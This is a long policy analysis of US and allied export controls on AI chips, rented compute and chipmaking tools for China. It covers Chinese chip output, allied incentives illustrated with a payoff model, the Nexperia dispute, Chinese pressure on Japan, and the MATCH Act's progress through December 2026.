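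A company cannot stockpile computing power that it rents from a foreign data centre. Chinese companies turned to renting when the United States stopped them from buying the best chips. An October 2023 rule covered chips sent to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China but left unclear whether that included renting, as The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. Earlier official guidance had treated computing services as outside the controls, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand had become leading importers of AI chips, and that by January 2025 ByteDance, TikTok's owner, was one of the largest customers of Oracle's cloud.

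The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that China now has access to computing power equal to 4.6 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. This total includes Chinese chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and rented computing power. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, which reports the estimate, puts the rented part at 1 million. The institute expects the total to reach 8.8 million in 2027 and the rented part to reach 2.8 million, so renting would provide more than two fifths of the growth.

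That forecast may prove too high, because the United States has since restricted such renting. A rule issued on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre worldwide that gives companies based in China access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). The rule can apply to chips already installed if their owner starts renting them out in this way (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Data centres that already do so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026).

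The same rule is meant to stop chips from reaching China through third countries. It requires licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies, because the risk of diversion there is considered unusually high. None of these countries makes advanced lithography machines or HBM, so a full compute cut-off involves more governments than a cut-off of chipmaking tools does. Chip suppliers and data centres must do much of the checking, including finding out who ultimately owns their customers.

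Rented computing is better suited to coercion than chips or tools because the supplier can cut off access at once and restore it just as quickly, whereas a chip that has reached China stays there. But an AI model that a company has already trained on rented chips remains useful after the company loses access.

### How much computing power China can produce

Estimates of Chinese AI chip output in 2025 differ by a factor of four. The House Select Committee on the CCP noted that the US government put Huawei's production at no more than 200,000 Ascend chips, while another analysis put it at 800,000. The American Enterprise Institute wrote that Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 chips that year, but that most used processors TSMC had made in Taiwan before sanctions took effect. This helps explain the difference, because the lower estimate covers only chips that Huawei could make in China.

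Chinese output is growing as that stock runs out. Huawei expects to ship about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, twice as many as in 2025, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 in *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增* (2026). Chinese manufacturers plan to raise their output of advanced wafers from about 30,000 a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030. Making advanced chips without EUV machines is expensive. SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs an estimated 40–50% more than TSMC's, and as few as 20% of the chips may work.

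Counting chips makes China look closer to the United States than it is, because Huawei's best chip has about a quarter of the computing power of Nvidia's. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) compares the total computing power of the two companies' output. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) compares the computing power of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest data centre in the world.

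| What the estimate compares | Chinese figure as a share of the other | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of all AI chips made by Huawei and by Nvidia | About 4% | Somala and Bye |
| Chip production capacity of China and of the US-led supply chain | 1–2% | American Enterprise Institute |
| Computing power for training AI in China and the United States | About 6% | ServerNews |
| Huawei's Horinger data centre and Colossus 2 | 7% | Cottier |
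| All AI computing power in China and the United States, 2025 | 14% | Bernstein, in 聯合新聞網 |

The estimates of production are lower than those of computing power in use, probably because China has relied heavily on foreign chips. Nvidia supplied about 2.2 million of the 4 million AI chips sold in China in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026).

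Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200, the best chip it had been allowed to ship to China, as Maggie Eastland reported in *Business Standard* in December 2026. Chinese officials had also privately told companies to stop buying from Nvidia, according to 聯合新聞網. Few chip sales are left to stop, so the allies can now threaten mainly to cut off rented computing, lithography machines and servicing.

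### Whether each restriction weakens the next

ASML and other toolmakers argue that restrictions encourage China to replace foreign equipment, leaving the allies with less to withhold later. In the etching example, if Chinese firms raised their own supply from 20 tools to 50, a joint cut-off would deprive the factories of 50 tools instead of 80. Rhodium Group reports a similar argument about servicing from Dutch and Japanese toolmakers, who say that if they withdrew, Chinese engineers would quickly take over the work and the toolmakers would no longer see how Chinese factories use their machines.

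Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich argue in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* that American controls have "turbocharged" China's efforts to stop using American tools. Chinese factories have turned to suppliers at home and in third countries, which costs American firms revenue they could have spent on research. Two American toolmakers, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, paid for the report, which is a reason for caution. But its main criticism is of controls that the United States imposes alone, and the rise in Dutch and Japanese sales gives that criticism some support.

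The usual reply is that China was already trying to replace foreign tools before the controls. CSIS traces the policy to a 2006 science plan that called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors, and notes that a state fund had invested in the toolmaker AMEC by 2015. Research spending by the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly in the last two years of the data. China also came to dominate solar-cell manufacturing equipment, which the United States never restricted. The controls therefore cannot be the main cause of the drive for self-sufficiency, although they may have strengthened it.

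According to CSIS, Chinese leaders treated the American restrictions on ZTE, a telecommunications company, as a turning point in 2018. The following year the memory-chip maker YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology from its factories, with more than 800 people working on it full time. No significant American controls applied to YMTC at that point, but it feared they might come. A country therefore cannot preserve its leverage just by holding a threat in reserve.

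A ban by one country gives Chinese firms a reason to develop their own tools while other countries keep selling them components and expertise that help them do so. A joint ban gives them the same reason but less help, so they are less likely to succeed. CSIS suggests that stockpiling foreign machines may have temporarily reduced demand for Chinese ones. If so, fear of future controls delayed the switch to Chinese machines as well as encouraging it.

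China's progress in making its own chipmaking tools has so far varied more with how hard each tool is to make than with how strict the controls are. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese etching and deposition tools are at or near the standard that advanced chips require, although Chinese firms would struggle to make enough of them quickly. China is furthest behind in lithography, which has faced the tightest restrictions for longest. Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai toolmaker, hopes to build up to 12 DUV machines by the end of 2026, and a state company with apparent links to it aims for 20 by the end of 2027, according to *Китайские производители памяти CXMT и YMTC закупили у ASML литографы* (2026). Chinese factories still prefer ASML's immersion machines and have been buying about 90 a year.

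China is further from making its own EUV machines than its own etching and deposition tools. It has reportedly built an EUV prototype by reverse-engineering older ASML equipment, according to TrendForce (2025), but one UBS estimate puts Chinese EUV technology about ten years behind ASML's. The allies can therefore expect EUV to give them leverage for years. Their leverage over etching and deposition tools is shrinking whether or not they use it, so they gain less by saving that threat for later.

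## Why allies join, why they hold back, and how China presses them

How much equipment China would lose in a cut-off depends on what each allied government does when Washington asks it to stop selling. If a government agrees, its firms lose revenue and Beijing may retaliate, but if it refuses, China gets the equipment and Washington may retaliate. The chance p that the allies carry out a threat therefore depends on how much each would lose by joining and how much it worries about China.

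### When holding back pays

In the earlier etching example, Chinese factories normally buy 50 American, 30 Japanese and 20 Chinese tools a year. Suppose the United States has stopped selling. Japan can replace 30 of the lost American tools, so China loses only 20. It can hold back and sell only its usual 30, so China loses 50. Or it can join the ban, so China loses 80.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose Japan earns 1 unit from each tool it sells, and its government would pay v units to keep one tool out of China. Washington would penalise Japan 15 units for replacing American sales, and Beijing would penalise it 15 units for joining the ban.

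| Japan's choice | Change in sales | Tools China loses | Penalty | Payoff | v = 0.2 | v = 1 | v = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace American sales | +30 | 20 | 15, from Washington | 15 + 20v | 19 | 35 | 55 |
| Hold back | 0 | 50 | None | 50v | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| Join the ban | −30 | 80 | 15, from Beijing | 80v − 45 | −29 | 35 | 115 |

Holding back is the best choice if v is between 0.5 and 1.5. A government in that range would like China to have fewer tools, but not enough to give up its own sales and face retaliation. The 2023 understanding was somewhat like this, since outside lithography the Dutch and Japanese mainly promised not to take over the business American companies lost. Tokyo Electron's later sales to listed Chinese companies suggest that Japan did not fully keep this promise.

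Beijing and Washington can change Japan's choice without changing its opinion of China. If Beijing doubled its penalty to 30, Japan would join only if v were above 2. If Washington paid Japan 15 for joining, v would need only to exceed 1. US sales matter even more. If American firms were still selling and replaced 60% of what Japan withheld, a Japanese ban would deprive China of only 12 tools, and v would have to exceed 3.75 to justify it. An ally therefore has little reason to stop selling before the United States does, or to keep its ban once the United States resumes sales.

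The table treats each country as a single actor, but companies lose the sales while governments get most of the security benefit. A government that ignored its companies' losses would join more readily than the table implies. Few governments ignore those losses, especially when a company is as important to the national economy as ASML is to the Netherlands.

### What the toolmakers would lose

Published figures for ASML's dependence on China measure different things. Caixin's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026) puts China's share of the company's total sales in 2025 at 33%. TrendForce cites ASML's earnings presentation, where 33% is China's share of system sales, which include machines but not servicing or upgrades. According to ASML's *Financial performance*, system sales came to €24.5 billion that year and total sales to €32.7 billion. Chinese customers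 therefore spent about €8.1 billion on machines, or about a quarter of ASML's total sales.

Some sources also give a figure of 29% for 2025. This could be China's share of total sales, in which case Chinese customers spent about €1.4 billion more on servicing and upgrades. But Caixin gives 29% as the share for 2023, so someone may have attached it to the wrong year.

China's share of ASML's system sales recovered to 23% in the third quarter of 2026 from a low of 14%, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Those sales were worth about €1.9 billion, close to China's quarterly average for 2025. They make up a smaller share than they did then because ASML's other customers are buying much more.

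This boom has reduced the revenue the Netherlands would lose by joining a ban. ASML expects demand for its machines to exceed what it can build in 2027 and 2028, so other customers might buy many of the machines that Chinese factories no longer could. They would not buy all of them, because Chinese factories mostly want DUV machines, while demand elsewhere is most acute for EUV. The shortage could also end before a ban did. ASML still has a large Chinese market to lose, and its finance chief, Roger Dassen, expects strong demand there to continue in 2027 and beyond, according to Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’*.

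Tokyo Electron has more at stake in relative terms, since 44% of its 2024 revenue came from China. But dependence on China alone cannot explain why allies are more reluctant than the United States. The American toolmaker Applied Materials earned $8.53 billion in China in its 2025 financial year, 30% of its sales, according to The Standard's *Samsung, SK Hynix test Chinese chip tools as hedge against US risks*. The United States restricted its own firms anyway, which suggests that governments differ at least as much in how they see China (v in the table) as in what they would lose.

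### Europe's other adversary

*The Illusion of Tech Solidarity*, an essay by Cheri Pong in Modern Diplomacy, attributes this difference to power. It argues that because the United States is the dominant state and China is close to matching it, American officials see any Chinese advance as a loss, even when trade makes both countries richer. European countries have no such position to defend and care more about what they gain from trade. Pong's main example is the first Trump administration's campaign to keep Huawei out of allied 5G networks. Washington threatened to share less intelligence, yet Britain gave its operators until 2027 to remove Huawei equipment, France is phasing it out as licences expire by 2028, and Germany put off removal until 2029.

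Pong concludes that a joint technology policy is out of reach. The example supports a weaker claim, because all three countries moved in the direction Washington wanted, though years later than it asked. The Netherlands has also forgone all EUV sales to China.

European governments are more worried about Russia than about China. NATO's 2022 strategy calls Russia the most significant and direct threat to its members, and uses milder language about China. When Russia invaded Ukraine that year, the EU accepted heavy losses of energy and trade to impose sanctions. Those sanctions show that European countries can agree on a costly embargo and sustain it, but the target was a neighbour attacking another European country. Taiwan is far from Europe, and a government spending heavily to defend itself against Russia will be less willing to risk its trade with China too.

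Fear of Russia can also push European governments towards Washington. They rely on American weapons and intelligence, so the United States could ask for help with chip controls in return. The EU has already sanctioned some Chinese companies for selling to Russia's arms industry. European cooperation over chips may therefore depend partly on how the war in Ukraine goes.

### South Korean factories on Chinese soil

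South Korea is exposed to China through production as well as sales. Samsung makes 40% of its NAND flash, the memory used for storage, in Xi'an, while SK Hynix makes 40% of its DRAM in Wuxi and 30% of its NAND in Dalian, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix pour fresh investment into aging China factories*. The article also reports that in 2025 Samsung increased its investment in Xi'an by 68% and SK Hynix increased its investment in Wuxi by 102%. The AI boom has made even older types of memory very profitable.

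Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China run on American etching tools, so they need American permission. In 2023 the US Commerce Department made them "validated end users", which let them import certain controlled tools without a licence for each one. It withdrew that status in 2025 and replaced it with annual licences. According to The Straits Times' *Samsung, SK Hynix upgrading China plants to make more advanced chips*, the department said it would license what the existing factories needed to keep running, but not to expand capacity or upgrade technology. Both companies are upgrading their plants anyway, and say they are consulting closely with Washington.

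Annual US licences for South Korean chip factories in China give the United States a way to punish South Korea if it stays out of a joint cut-off. China can also put pressure on these factories, because they need Chinese workers, power and permits. If asked to join, South Korea would risk Chinese action against the factories if it agreed and American action if it refused. At least for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the United States doesn't need South Korea's agreement, because US rules already cover South Korean exports to China.

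The companies have responded to this uncertainty by looking for alternatives. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Samsung and SK Hynix have been testing etching tools from the Chinese firm AMEC for about two years, partly because they fear that Washington will extend its restrictions to the servicing of tools they already own. Samsung denies having tested AMEC tools for its Chinese factory. If the reports are right, two companies with excellent contacts in Washington take the risk of a servicing cut-off seriously. Buying from AMEC would also help it compete with the toolmakers whose products the allies might want to withhold.

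The Chinese memory maker YMTC raised its share of China's NAND market from 28% in 2025 to 38.5% in the second quarter of 2026, while Samsung and SK Hynix both lost share. In this market, withholding a tool from a South Korean factory may help a Chinese company, even though every withheld tool harms China in the payoff table.

### Whether Washington should pay

Park argues that allied cooperation will last only if the United States acknowledges that its AI controls affect some allied economies more than others, and offsets the costs. When Japan agreed to restrict exports of chipmaking tools in 2023, some policymakers and business leaders in Tokyo worried that the decision would provoke Beijing and hurt firms that rely on Chinese customers. Compensation would address both worries even if Japan did not share the American view of China.

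Compensation also has drawbacks. It gives allies a reason to exaggerate their losses, and China can infer little from it about the allies' resolve. A Japanese ban that lasted only as long as American payments would be only as reliable as the American budget. But China may care only whether its supplies will stop, not why. Payments could therefore raise p even if they were no evidence of Japanese resolve.

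American policy towards South Korea has gone the other way. SK Hynix's American subsidiary, Solidigm, plans to spend about $45 billion on two memory factories in New York State, according to TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026). *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (Lee, 2026) recounts that the company hoped to pay for part of this by producing more in Dalian with American tools. The Commerce Department was reluctant to let the tools go there, in case they expanded or upgraded the Chinese plant. Lee complains that Washington burdens the companies whose investment and cooperation it needs. The department's objection is reasonable if the aim is to deny China chipmaking capacity, but South Korean companies learn from it that helping the United States does not earn them leniency. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, soon published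 a commentary urging them to resist American pressure.

### Nexperia and the speed of Chinese retaliation

The 2025 dispute over Nexperia is the clearest example of China putting pressure on a single chip ally. Nexperia, a chipmaker in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, belongs to the Chinese group Wingtech. Its chips are cheap and simple, but cars need them for airbags, lighting and power systems, and carmakers cannot easily switch to uncertified alternatives.

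The Nexperia dispute began with American export controls. The United States put Nexperia's owner, Wingtech, on its Entity List in December 2024, and in September 2025 it extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by a listed one. *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination* (Tan, 2026) describes how the Dutch government then invoked Cold War-era emergency powers to intervene in Nexperia. The government denied that it was responding to American pressure, but according to court documents, Dutch officials had told Nexperia it might escape the American restrictions if it removed its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng.

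The Dutch order barred Nexperia for one year from making significant changes to its assets, intellectual property, operations or staff, according to IO+'s *Chinese court freezes €270 million in Nexperia holdings* (2026). The government feared that the company's technology and production would move to China. A Dutch business court, the Enterprise Chamber, then suspended Zhang and put Wingtech's shares under independent management.

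Beijing responded in October by restricting exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. The head of Nexperia's Chinese unit told Yicai Global that about 70% of the company's shipments had come from one assembly and testing plant in Dongguan (*Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*, 2026). By the end of the month, Volvo and Volkswagen had warned that factories might have to close.

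Relief came partly through a deal that the Dutch took no part in negotiating. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a one-year truce in their trade war. The United States delayed its ownership rule and cut tariffs, while China paused its controls on rare earths, metals that many high-technology products need. On 1 November China said it would ease the Nexperia restrictions. The Dutch government held its own talks with Beijing and suspended its order later that month, but Tan reports that European carmakers did not find a way round the shortage until January 2026.

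The governments settled the export restrictions and left the fight over ownership to the courts. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber kept its measures in place while it investigated Nexperia. In August a Dongguan court froze Nexperia's stakes in five Chinese subsidiaries for three years as part of Wingtech's claim for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) in damages, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*. In November Nexperia sued Wingtech for $2 billion. Wingtech has also rejected a plan that would leave it with the Chinese business and only a minority stake in the rest, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*.

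The Chinese restrictions worked fairly well as coercion. The Dutch government could see what Beijing objected to, the harm was severe, and Beijing began to lift the restrictions before the Dutch had suspended their order, which made the promise of relief easy to believe. But Wingtech did not get its company back, because the Dutch government could suspend its own order but not the court's. Wingtech's revenue in the first half of 2026 was more than 90% lower than a year earlier.

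The case shows how quickly China can penalise cooperation with the United States, and how widely the harm can spread. The companies that warned of closures were German and Swedish. If the Netherlands joined a cut-off of chipmaking tools, it might have to resist other European governments as well as China. The case is less informative about Dutch policy on chipmaking tools, because the order that The Hague gave up concerned one maker of simple chips, and its licensing rules for ASML's machines stayed in force.

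### Punishing Japan over Taiwan

China has acted against Japan repeatedly since November 2025, when the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested that Japan's military might intervene if China used force against Taiwan. It restricted exports to Japanese organisations on 24 February 2026 and again on 29 June. China Daily's *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities* (2026) reports that the June measures ban Chinese firms from selling goods with both civilian and military uses to 20 Japanese organisations, including defence research centres and Mitsubishi companies. Foreigners are also banned from passing such Chinese-made goods on to these organisations, so China now claims power over other countries' trade much as the United States does. Another 20 organisations face stricter checks.

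In September China began requiring importers of Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas that chip factories use to form thin films on wafers, to pay a deposit of up to 99.2%. The official reason is that the gas is sold at unfairly low prices, and the measure is provisional until a final ruling, according to ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026). Jiji Press' *Japan to Assess Impact from China's Antidumping Measures* describes the measure as apparently part of the campaign that followed Takaichi's remarks. Japan is the leading producer of the purest grades, so Chinese chip factories will bear some of the cost.

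China's measures against Japan seem to have more to do with Taiwan than with Japan's chip controls. China's Commerce Ministry said in June that its aim was to stop Japan from remilitarising and acquiring nuclear weapons, and Japan had been restricting chipmaking tools since 2023 without facing a campaign on this scale. The measures are therefore better evidence of what Japan might suffer for helping Taiwan in a war. Such a war is also when the allies would be most likely to consider a full cut-off.

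China's trade restrictions on Japan over Taiwan could even make Japan more willing to join coordinated chip controls, because they leave Beijing with less to threaten if Japan tightens its own. *China Daily* itself says that the February measures failed to deter Japan. In the payoff table, the extra penalty for joining keeps an ally out, and China has already imposed part of that penalty on Japan.

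### A friendlier approach to the Dutch

China treated the Netherlands more gently in 2026. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, visited Beijing in November, and the two governments published Government.nl's *Declaration of Common Understanding between the Netherlands and China* (2026). They agreed to keep discussing semiconductors through existing channels and "reaffirmed the importance of the bilateral export control consultations". The wording shows that these consultations already existed. The declaration contains no commitment to grant licences or change the rules.

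Xinhua's *China ready to deepen practical cooperation with Netherlands* (2026) gives the Chinese account of the meeting. Foreign minister Wang Yi raised Taiwan first, saying he hoped the Dutch would honour the one-China principle through concrete actions. He later asked for a fair and predictable business environment for Chinese companies in the Netherlands, an evident reference to the Nexperia dispute.

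Regular talks could serve the allies as well as China. Dutch officials could use them to warn Beijing privately that servicing would stop if China attacked Taiwan, which is hard to say in public because official policy is neutral between countries. But they could also privately reassure Beijing that servicing would continue. The United States would not know which message they had given, and might be reluctant to rely on Dutch help as a result.

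### Collective answers to pressure on one ally

Victor Cha, a political scientist at Georgetown University, has proposed that countries facing Chinese economic pressure promise to retaliate together, a strategy he calls "collective resilience". The members would identify goods that China buys mainly from them and threaten to restrict those goods if China punished any one member. If the threat deters China, the members never have to give up any sales.

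Tan applies the idea to Nexperia, arguing that the United States and its allies could have warned Beijing that if it stopped exports of Nexperia chips, they would jointly restrict machine tools, chemical ingredients and aircraft components. The United States and the EU each buy 15–16% of China's exports, so together they have far more influence over China than either has alone. Tan admits that the threat is believable only if every member takes part every time.

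That condition is hard to meet, because the members face the same choice as in the payoff table. A country that China has not punished would have to give up sales and risk retaliation to support one that it has, while others might take its customers. The rule would also have to define what counts as an attack. A ban on Nexperia's exports is an obvious case, but the charge on Japanese dichlorosilane takes the form of an ordinary anti-dumping measure, and a reluctant member could accept China's explanation. The United States might also settle its own dispute with Beijing while its allies were still bearing the cost of theirs.

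Chipmaking tools are among the goods that China would find hardest to replace. If the allies restricted them in a trade dispute, they would have less to withhold in a crisis over Taiwan. Tan's list avoids this problem by using other goods.

The EU already has a legal tool for collective retaliation. It adopted the Anti-Coercion Instrument in 2023, after China blocked imports from Lithuania over the opening of a Taiwanese office in Vilnius. The instrument applies when a foreign government uses or threatens trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state change a particular decision. The European Commission investigates, and member states decide by qualified majority whether coercion has taken place. If talks fail, the Commission can respond with tariffs, export restrictions, or limits on investment and public contracts.

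No single government can veto that decision, so the instrument avoids the main weakness of EU sanctions. In principle, Europe could use it to impose restrictions on sales of chipmaking tools that explicitly name China. But it covers only economic coercion, so a Chinese attack on Taiwan would not trigger it unless China also put economic pressure on Europe. China might well do that if European governments threatened sanctions.

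The instrument's slowness is a more serious problem. The Commission's investigation can take about four months and the member states' decision another two, with time for negotiation after that. Volkswagen and Volvo were warning of closures within about a month of the Dutch intervention. The EU did not use the instrument in that dispute, and the worst was over before the procedure could have finished. The instrument suits a long campaign like the one against Lithuania better than a sudden shortage. Japan and South Korea are outside the EU, so it does not protect them.

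### What Beijing can infer from dissent

When an allied minister objects to American demands, Chinese officials have to decide whether the ally would really stay out of a cut-off or is bargaining with Washington. They can learn less from an objection when allies have more to gain by objecting, because governments that intend to join are then more likely to object too, in the hope of concessions. Suppose Beijing starts by giving a government an even chance of joining. It expects a public objection nine times out of ten if the government intends to refuse, and six times out of ten if it intends to join. After hearing an objection, Beijing should lower its estimate only from 50% to 40%. If willing governments objected just one time in ten, it should lower the estimate to 10%.

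Allies can gain a lot by complaining, so their complaints are ambiguous evidence of what they would do. European governments that oppose the MATCH Act, for instance, would have reason to do so even if they planned to restrict servicing, since they would want to make that decision themselves. Berendsen's visit to Beijing is similarly ambiguous, because he signed the declaration with China five days after new EU controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools took effect. A Chinese official could see the declaration as a sign of Dutch reluctance, or the controls as a sign that the reluctance makes little difference.

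Chinese state media have published the more encouraging interpretation. Zhang (2026), in *Dutch FM concludes China visit amid efforts to adjust China ties*, cites Chinese experts who think the new Dutch government wants to adjust its relations with China after semiconductor disputes that arose "under US influence". Such articles are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe, because they also serve to encourage the Dutch.

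Beijing can judge allies better by their record than by their speeches. From the blocked EUV sale of 2019 to the immersion lithography controls of 2023 and 2024, the Dutch often did less than Washington wanted or acted later, but they did act. Britain, France and Germany handled Huawei in much the same way. Judging by this record, an ally that objects is more likely to delay and adopt narrower rules than to refuse outright.

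If allies took some months to stop selling, a threat to restrict China's AI industry over many years would do less harm, but still some. The delay could matter far more in a crisis over Taiwan. If Beijing expected the fighting to end within weeks, it could disregard a halt in Dutch and Japanese sales even if it was quite sure the halt would eventually come.

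## The MATCH Act and the attempt to compel alignment

Allied governments have usually restricted chipmaking tools later and more narrowly than Washington wanted. In April 2026 members of both parties in Congress introduced a bill meant to end the delay. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would give allies a fixed period to match American controls, and would apply American law to their companies' exports if they did not. Because the bill makes no demand of China, its policy towards China is denial, but it would coerce the allies with a demand, a deadline and a promise of relief.

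### What the bill asks of allies

Three versions of the MATCH Act are public. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) on 2 April. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) followed on 13 April. Baumgartner offered a softer text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), when the House Foreign Affairs Committee took up his bill on 22 April.

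All three would have officials draw up two lists: chipmaking tools that China cannot yet make well enough or in sufficient volume, and Chinese factories that should not receive foreign equipment. An ally would have to block shipments of the listed tools to anywhere in China, and of almost any equipment to the listed factories. The country-wide ban exempts factories that foreign companies already own in China, such as those of Samsung and SK Hynix.

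| | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | House committee text, 22 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Licences for exports | Denied | Denied | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at listed factories | Licence, to be denied | Licence, to be denied | Licence, with no stated policy of denial |
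| American rules follow if | Officials cannot certify that every ally has matched | Officials certify that a particular ally has not matched and that diplomacy has failed | Officials cannot certify that every ally has matched |
| Expiry | After five years | None | After five years |

If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the Senate deadline would fall on 30 May 2027, or 28 August with the full extension. The House committee's deadline would fall on 28 August, or 27 October with the extension. Chinese factories have recently bought about 90 immersion lithography machines a year. At that rate, they could buy 37 more in 150 days, or 74 in 300. To grant an extension, officials would have to tell Congress what they had done to prevent stockpiling, and certify that the ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" to adopt the controls. None of the versions requires measures against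 stockpiling during the initial period.

The April bills name all DUV immersion machines, cobalt deposition tools, cryogenic etching tools (which carve at very low temperatures) and tools for making the vertical connections in stacked memory chips. The committee text no longer names these etching and deposition tools. It covers equipment that already faces a presumption of denial, and other tools that it lists by their number on the American control list. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reported that the sponsors had dropped the blanket ban on cryogenic etching but kept the one on immersion lithography.

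The opening statement of Congress's views in the first House bill mentions 15 Chinese companies, ten of them toolmakers. The bill's binding sections name Huawei and the contract chipmaker Hua Hong, include SMIC, CXMT and YMTC by reference to an earlier law, and cover all Chinese toolmakers as a class. The committee text no longer names Huawei or Hua Hong, but it still covers any Chinese-owned factory that makes advanced chips. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) explains that sponsors wanted to restrict whole companies because a company can buy a tool for an older factory and later move it to an advanced one.

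Germany may face its own deadline. The bill counts components as equipment and defines an "allied supplier country" as any friendly country that makes listed equipment. Under the committee text, officials must consider optics, which could include those made by the German company Carl Zeiss.

### What follows a missed deadline

The MATCH Act would require the Commerce Department to extend its jurisdiction to the exports of any ally that did not match American controls. This would largely undo the exemption that Japan and the Netherlands received in December 2024 from the widened foreign direct product rule. The bill would cover foreign tools with any American content and, like that rule, would count almost any chip as American.

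The department could also restrict components, for example by forbidding the use of lasers from Cymer, ASML's Californian subsidiary, in machines bound for China. The Dutch government would find this harder to resist than a direct claim over Dutch machines, because the lasers are made in the United States. The committee text also refers officials to an existing rule against servicing or otherwise dealing in illegally exported goods. It requires letters to the chief executives of foreign toolmakers, setting out their obligations under American law and the penalties for violating it.

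An ally that matched the controls later could regain its own jurisdiction, but not automatically. Officials "may" lift the American rules when an ally complies, whereas they "shall" restore them within 60 days of finding that it has weakened its controls. The House texts also give each ally less assurance, because if even one ally failed the test, the American licence requirement for servicing would apply at every listed factory, whichever country the engineers came from. Japan could therefore do everything the United States asked and still find Tokyo Electron's servicing under American licensing because the Netherlands had refused. The Senate bill assesses each country separately, which gives each one a better reason to comply.

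### From April to December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the amended bill by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). It adopted one further amendment from Baumgartner by voice vote. On the same day it approved a bill on multilateral coordination of semiconductor supply chains by 44 votes to none, so the eight opponents did not object to coordination as such.

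The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, lobbied against the MATCH Act in Washington in June. By mid-July its supporters were moving to attach it, with two other chip bills, to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

European opposition grew as the defence bill neared completion. On 12 November three Republican committee chairmen in the House called for Congress to include the MATCH Act in the bill, and on 18 November IO+ reported that the Dutch government had formally rejected the act. A week later the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing that his government was focused on making sure the act would not pass, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access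 To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026). On 30 November the EU said that export controls must be "agreed, not imposed".

These efforts did not keep the bill out of the defence package. Eastland reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last congressional leader to agree to attach it. They described the changes as minimal, with one concession to toolmakers such as ASML, which would need American permission to service restricted machines but would not face an outright ban. The House committee text had already moved in that direction in April. As of 4 December 2026 the MATCH Act was not law, and neither chamber had voted on the combined text. The negotiators had not released that text, so the deadline and the certification in the final version remained unknown.

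### The case for forcing the issue

Supporters first point to the unequal treatment of American toolmakers, which, as ChinaTalk explains, cannot service equipment in advanced Chinese factories while ASML and Tokyo Electron can. Washington imposed controls first, in 2022, and gave its allies time to follow. Many in Congress think they have had long enough. The rise in ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to listed Chinese companies gives their case some support. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, also argues in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that without these machines China cannot make its own advanced chips, and probably will not be able to for years.

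Supporters also want to protect American companies from losing business to allied ones. The committee text forbids officials to use the extension in ways that harm American firms' technological lead over their allied competitors, and it states that nothing in the bill directs them to adopt controls that allies do not match. If officials relied on that second clause, the United States would give up sales only when its allies did too. That is fair to American toolmakers, but in 2022 Washington accepted losses before it asked anyone else to, and the record of sanctions suggests that partners respond when the country seeking their support accepts losses first.

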